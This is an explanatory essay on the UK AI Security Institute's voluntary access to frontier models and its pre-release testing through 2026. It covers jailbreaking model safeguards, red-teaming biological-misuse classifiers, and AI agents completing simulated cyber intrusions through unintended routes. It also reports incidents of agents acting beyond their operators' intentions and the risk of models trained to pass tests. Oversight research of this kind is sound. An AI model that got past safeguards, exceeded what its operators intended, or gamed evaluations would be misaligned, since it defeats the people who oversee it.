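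In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers. The minister replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). That didn't answer the question, because AISI tests a few general-purpose models before anyone uses them, and a hospital regulator can't do much about a model that a company hasn't released.

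People also mean different things by a "statutory footing" for AISI. The Tony Blair Institute wanted it to be an independent body at arm's length from ministers, but not a regulator. That would make it harder for a minister to close AISI or to rewrite its list of risks, as Kyle did, but it would not oblige a company to hand over a model. A power to demand access would do that, and a power to block a release would go further.

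There is a reasonable case against compulsory access, since companies may tell a partner more than they would tell an inspector, and a legal minimum can become the most that anyone provides. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, reported that AISI was the only body outside the US to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models that year, and it did so without any power to require it. They compared its work to crash-testing a car or trialling a drug, but AISI, unlike a drug regulator, cannot keep a product off the market.

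Voluntary access is also likely to fail when it matters most, because a company with a worrying model and an impatient rival has a reason to refuse AISI. Past cooperation can't show what a company would do in that situation, since it loses little by sharing a well-behaved model.

### The argument in late 2026

Events in the summer of 2026 made the question more urgent. The AI minister said in a September statement that AI agents had acted beyond their operators' intentions in several incidents, some of them reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). A week later the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). A separate regulator could demand the models and leave AISI's scientists to test them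 without also having to enforce the rules.

By then it was harder to tell who was responsible for a decision. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, reported that the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had spread technology policy across the government in July. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that ministers were struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

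On 12 October Kanishka Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The Cabinet Office announced that the government would explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect essential services from AI systems that evade human control. Narayan also said developers should not release a model if they couldn't adequately control its risks, though he had no power to order them not to.

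The government then tabled a new clause for the bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported that it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes the clause in that form, it would change AISI's position much more than the new name did, even if the power belongs to ministers and AISI only carries out the tests.

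The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, found ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. These included the lack of a statutory power to access models and the lack of a power to restrict or halt their deployment. The committee praised AISI's work but warned that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagreed about a model's safety. It also acknowledged that most leading developers were in the United States and China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction.

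On 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. He feared that Britain could lose access to the best models if it passed its own law, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026). Officials also worried that AISI might lose its early access if there were a new regulator. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

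Reynolds's position is logically compatible with the October clause, because a government can want the power to inspect a company it is worried about without requiring every developer to submit every model. But a company that would withdraw its models because of a testing duty might also object to inspections, so his argument counts against the inspection power too.

The threat is plausible because Britain is a much smaller market than the United States, though a company that left would still lose money and customers. Nobody knows which companies would leave, if any. If Reynolds is right about them, the voluntary system is also less secure than it looks, because AISI can test models only as long as their developers find its requests acceptable.

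## Access to company models and the testing done since 2023

Anyone can test a model after its release by using it as a customer would. Before release, the model runs only on computers its developer controls, so AISI can't check it for dangers unless the developer gives it access. The UK had to get this access without a law requiring companies to give it.

Testers also need the right version of the model. If they get the ordinary product, they may learn mostly how often it refuses requests. If the company switches off the safeguards, testers can measure what the model would do for an attacker who had bypassed them. With the weights, they could run the model on secure government computers, retrain it and study its internal workings.

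### "Early or priority access"

Sunak announced on 12 June 2023 that the three companies had committed to give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". The "or" meant that a company could keep its word either by showing officials a model months before its release or by giving them priority access to one already on sale. Sunak didn't specify which models the promise covered, how long the testers would have or what kind of access they would get. A week later it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share, according to The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023).

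Even a vague promise was worth having, because companies were becoming more secretive. OpenAI had declined to give details of GPT-4 or the computing power used to train it, citing competition and safety. GovAI's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* recommended a voluntary pilot in which companies would give the government information such as the results of their capability tests. That would have been easier to arrange than government testing, but ministers would still have been relying on the companies' own testing.

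TIME later reported that Sunak had secured the promise at the Downing Street meeting in May. The two sides negotiated the wording of the announcement but not the technical details, and a small team in Downing Street then had to work out what they had agreed.

### The request for the weights

The government asked the companies for their models' weights, and they refused to consider it. The weights were the companies' most valuable property, and they had spent millions of dollars protecting them from theft. They also feared that if they gave the weights to one government, others would demand them too, including undemocratic ones. According to TIME, officials soon realised that they could run their planned tests through a chat interface. They dropped the request and privately admitted that it had been a mistake.

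Not having the weights probably didn't limit AISI's testing much at the time. Testers don't need them to ask a model about microbiology or try to get past its safeguards, and in January 2025 AISI still lacked the staff and equipment to study a frontier model's weights. The lack of access may matter more as models improve. Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that evaluations couldn't confidently rule out every risk and that some of the experiments needed for more confidence could only be done inside the companies. He said AISI would ask again, "more intensely", if it needed the weights.

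The interface would send AISI's questions through the companies' own computers, and a company that could read them might train its model to pass the tests without removing the dangerous behaviour. The companies therefore agreed not to log the tests or make individual testers identify themselves. In return, the testers agreed not to type classified information into the models.

AISI apparently had to trust the promise about logs, since an outside user can't see what a company records on its own servers. The rule about classified information was a greater drawback, because it stopped testers from including such information in their questions. They could still use it to decide what to ask and to judge whether an answer was dangerous.

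Irving's solution was to ask about something similar but safe. If a model can give detailed advice on experiments with a harmless virus, he argued, it can do the same for a dangerous one. His argument is convincing for general laboratory skills, such as working out why an experiment failed. It is less convincing when the danger lies in a particular fact, because the developer may have removed that fact from the training data, and the substitute question would then make the model look more dangerous than it is.

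TIME described the episode as an early lesson that the companies held the power. Officials concluded that good relations with the companies mattered more than winning the argument, because without their cooperation officials would have no models to test.

### What the companies agreed at Bletchley

On 2 November 2023, the second day of the summit, governments and companies agreed a statement on testing. The governments were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US, together with the European Union. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration the day before but did not join this statement.

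According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. They acknowledged that models should be tested for dangerous abilities before and after release. The governments planned to invest in their own testers, work towards common methods and share results with one another where it was safe.

In the statement, no company promises to give AISI a model. It sets no deadlines or penalties, and it is a chair's account of a meeting rather than a contract. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) and Information Age's *Bletchley Park AI summit takeaways* described the agreement as non-binding.

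The statement also gave governments a role in testing models "developed within their countries". Most of the companies were American, so on a literal reading the UK was responsible for little beyond Google DeepMind's work in London. Its access to other frontier models would depend on working with the US or on the earlier promise to Sunak.

In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) made the agreement sound firmer, saying that governments and companies had reached "a landmark agreement" to work together on testing models before their release. He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" the UK already had. That second agreement isn't in the published statement, and its terms don't seem to be public.

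Critics later accused AI companies of going back on their word by releasing models that governments hadn't tested. No published term was specific enough for the companies to have broken it, though they may have violated the spirit of what Sunak described.

Some of the governments were also lukewarm. The UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* quotes Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, warning that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability". The German government was "interestedly taking notice" of the new institute.

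The statement lists ten company names, but Hogarth (2024), in *Third progress report*, counted nine companies. He may have counted Google and Google DeepMind as one company, which they are, or used a list without xAI. The list in Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, for example, leaves out xAI and has nine names, but it lists both Google and Google DeepMind.

The AI Security Institute wrote in May 2024 that 11 countries had agreed to collaborate on testing. The 11 were ten countries and the European Union, but a footnote to the original statement explains that "countries" includes international organisations. The same 11 parties agreed to the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which refers to the Bletchley text.

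### The slow start in 2024

Hogarth announced on 5 February 2024 that AISI had begun testing models from leading companies before release. That same week, the companies complained about the process. They wanted AISI to work faster and to explain how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a fault, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by Gale (2024) in *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*.

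These were reasonable questions, since a company planning a launch needs to know whether the testers want three days or three months. The question about faults was harder for AISI to answer, because it had left release decisions to the companies and couldn't threaten any particular consequence.

Marc Warner, chief executive of the AISI contractor Faculty, thought the institute should focus on setting standards that other governments and companies could use in their own tests, since it couldn't test every released model itself. His plan would reach many more models and would also create plenty of work for companies like his. But a standard for companies' tests of their own models doesn't replace an outside check, and AISI had little experience to base a standard on.

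In May the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported "real engagement" from the companies but gave only one example, an unnamed frontier model that it had tested before release. The following month, Anthropic said it had given AISI a model before launch, which MLex's *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute* called "a rare move". This was a modest record seven months after Bletchley, given how many large companies were part of the agreement. The public evidence suggests that access came slowly, though some companies may have cooperated in private.

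The Anthropic model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AISI tested a nearly final version and sent the results to the US AI Safety Institute. An online post titled *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* argued that AISI had probably received the shallowest kind of access, since Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. It contrasted this with the access given by Google DeepMind, which had let outside testers turn down or switch off its safety filters.

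The argument isn't conclusive because it depends on what Anthropic left out, but the concern behind it is sound. Testers who have a few days with a model that keeps refusing requests may miss an ability that users later find with better techniques and months of trying.

### Sixteen models

*Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, reports that AISI had evaluated 16 models by its first anniversary. AISI had worked with companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The total is weak evidence of early access because it includes models that were already on the market. In April 2024, for example, AISI tested several publicly available models and found that even basic jailbreaks got past their safeguards.

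TIME identified three models that AISI had tested before release: Gemini Ultra, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and AISI tested both in advance, so public sources show at least four such tests by the end of that year.

| Date | Model tested before release | Public result |
|---|---|---|
| Probably early 2024 | Google's Gemini Ultra | No significant new risks, according to people with knowledge of the test |
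| June 2024 | Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | The company disclosed the test |
| October 2024 | The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Joint summary with the US institute |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o1 | Joint report with the US institute |
| 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent | More than a dozen weaknesses, followed by fixes |
| November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | Broke into a simulated company network in every run |

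The two joint tests followed a memorandum that the UK and US signed in April 2024. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* presented it as a way to carry out the commitments made at Bletchley. Working together let a company deal with one exercise instead of two, and tied the UK to a government with far more influence over American companies. In August OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the US institute access to their models before release, and within four months the two institutes had tested a model from each company.

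NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* summarizes the first exercise. TIME reported that the model was better than any other the institutes had tested at software engineering tasks that might speed up AI research, and that testers could "routinely" get around its safeguards. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a longer report on o1 that December.

Anthropic released the upgraded Claude on 22 October, and there is no public evidence that it changed the model or its safeguards because of the institutes' findings. It may have fixed some weaknesses quietly, or judged that this model wasn't capable enough for them to matter. But by the end of the year AISI couldn't point to a release that its findings had publicly changed, and TIME concluded that the institute had yet to prove that its tests made AI safer.

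The secrecy made this harder to judge. Ilott and Leung said AISI couldn't publish all its results because they often contained sensitive material, and AISI also cited the companies' intellectual property. But AISI could have disclosed when it had warned a company about a serious weakness, and whether the company fixed it before launch, without publishing a working jailbreak.

### Findings that changed a product

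There is better evidence from 2025, when AISI repeatedly attacked the safeguards meant to stop people using GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent to make biological weapons. OpenAI gave the testers a version that didn't refuse requests and let them see the reasoning of the system that monitored conversations for danger. The testers found more than a dozen weaknesses, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. OpenAI changed the product, how it enforced its policies and how it trained the classifiers that detect dangerous content.

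The American institute found two further weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker impersonate the user or take remote control of a session. Its attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

This is the clearest public case of AISI's testing making a product safer. It also shows how much deep access helps testers, because they could see why an attack had failed and adjust the next one instead of guessing.

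But OpenAI had good reason to welcome these findings, because it also wanted to prevent misuse of its product, and AISI was in effect giving it free advice on how to improve its safeguards. A finding that a company could address only by delaying a launch would cost it far more. There is no public case of a developer postponing or cancelling a release because of AISI.

### The hardest simulated network

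By December 2025 the AI Security Institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems. It had studied 16 in its first year and therefore at least 15 in its second, so the yearly number hardly rose even though the staff had grown a lot. The effort per model had probably increased, because building a computer network for an AI agent to attack takes much more work than asking a chatbot a few hundred questions.

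In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a cyber range (AISI's term for a simulated network) modelled on a small, weakly defended company network. An early version succeeded in three of ten attempts and a later one in six, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With only ten attempts each, that difference could easily be luck. The later version also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done.

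AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Earlier ranges had contained a weakness for the model to find, but the builders did not deliberately put one in Zero Energy.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
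| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its ranges before. Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence of reliability, because a model that succeeded 78% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding every time.

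AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) cautions that OpenAI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the public versions. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A real company's security staff would have had most of a day to notice a typical intrusion. Still, the two models found unintended routes into a well-protected network without human help.

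Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) also reported that the speed of progress had caught AISI off guard. This is awkward for a body founded to minimise surprise, though learning of the progress through a simulation is much better than learning of it through a real attack.

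Pre-release testing can allow little time. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI launched it the following week, and AISI published its results on 1 December. OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cyber abilities at launch. AISI's results supported that rating, but it isn't public whether they influenced it or anything else about the release.

The tests were useful even if they changed nothing at OpenAI, because the National Cyber Security Centre could use the government's own evidence when it told organisations to reassess their defences immediately. That benefit depends on AISI reporting its results in time. Companies with networks to protect learned of these results about two weeks after the model's launch.

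### Why the companies cooperate

The companies made their promise before Hogarth started hiring, so the Taskforce's recruits can't have obtained it. They are more likely to have helped turn it into tests. Giving outsiders an unreleased model without safeguards is risky, so a company would probably rather give one to people whose competence it knows. Irving had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung at OpenAI.

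The pattern of cooperation fits this explanation, since the three companies that AISI named as having worked with it by late 2024 included both of those employers. But the same three had made the promise to Sunak in 2023 and were building many of the best models, so the pattern would probably look similar if personal trust had played no part. AISI had also begun its first pre-release tests before Irving started work there in April 2024.

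Shared methods are easier to trace, because AISI used some of METR's tasks. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* reports that the company also asked METR for an independent assessment of the upgraded Claude. A developer that already uses an evaluator's methods will find it hard to dismiss those methods when a government uses them. But checks built from the same tasks can miss the same dangers, so a second reassuring result may add little evidence.

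The AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that developers keep working with it because its evaluations are "rigorous, reproducible and grounded in real‑world risk". The GPT-5 case supports this, since OpenAI got real improvements from the testing. But government testing also helps companies' reputations and perhaps gives ministers a reason to put off a law. Nobody outside the companies can say how much each motive counts.

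### The limits of goodwill

Voluntary access has worked better than its critics had reason to expect in early 2024. AISI now reports that it has access to leading models before release, "privileged access" to how companies develop them, and £66 million of funding a year. OpenAI supplied versions of its models without safeguards in 2025 and 2026, although no law required it to.

The weakness of this arrangement is that AISI depends on the companies' goodwill for access. Irving told TIME that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, and that this was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". AISI might therefore soften a report or hesitate to contradict a company in public. There is no evidence that it has done so, but outsiders would be unlikely to find out because so many of its results are unpublished.

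The companies also decide which promises to take seriously. In August 2025, 60 UK lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking a promise it had made at the Seoul summit the year before to publish information about its models' abilities and risks. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they objected to the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro without key safety information. Their letter came from the campaign group PauseAI, which is not neutral. But the complaint concerned the leading developer over which Britain should have had the most influence, since Google DeepMind is based in London.

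The Bletchley statement didn't settle access for the Americans either. Microsoft, Google and xAI had all joined it, yet in May 2026 Microsoft, xAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a new agreement to give US officials early access to models. Olson (2026), in *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills*, reported the agreement but argued that Britain was better placed than the US to oversee AI. Britain may well have the better testers, but the US has jurisdiction over most of the companies, which would matter more if one of them refused access.

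In November 2024, AISI leaders Ilott and Leung called the government's plan to put the institute on a statutory footing "a critical step" towards the power and independence it needed. Hersey (2024) reported in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* that legislation would also make it easier to work with more companies. The government had still not put the institute on a statutory footing two years later.

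A law could improve on this without letting AISI block a release. It could set a minimum testing period, require companies to provide a version of the model without safeguards, and require both sides to disclose afterwards whether the test took place and whether the company had dealt with any serious finding. The companies had asked for clarity on some of these points in February 2024.
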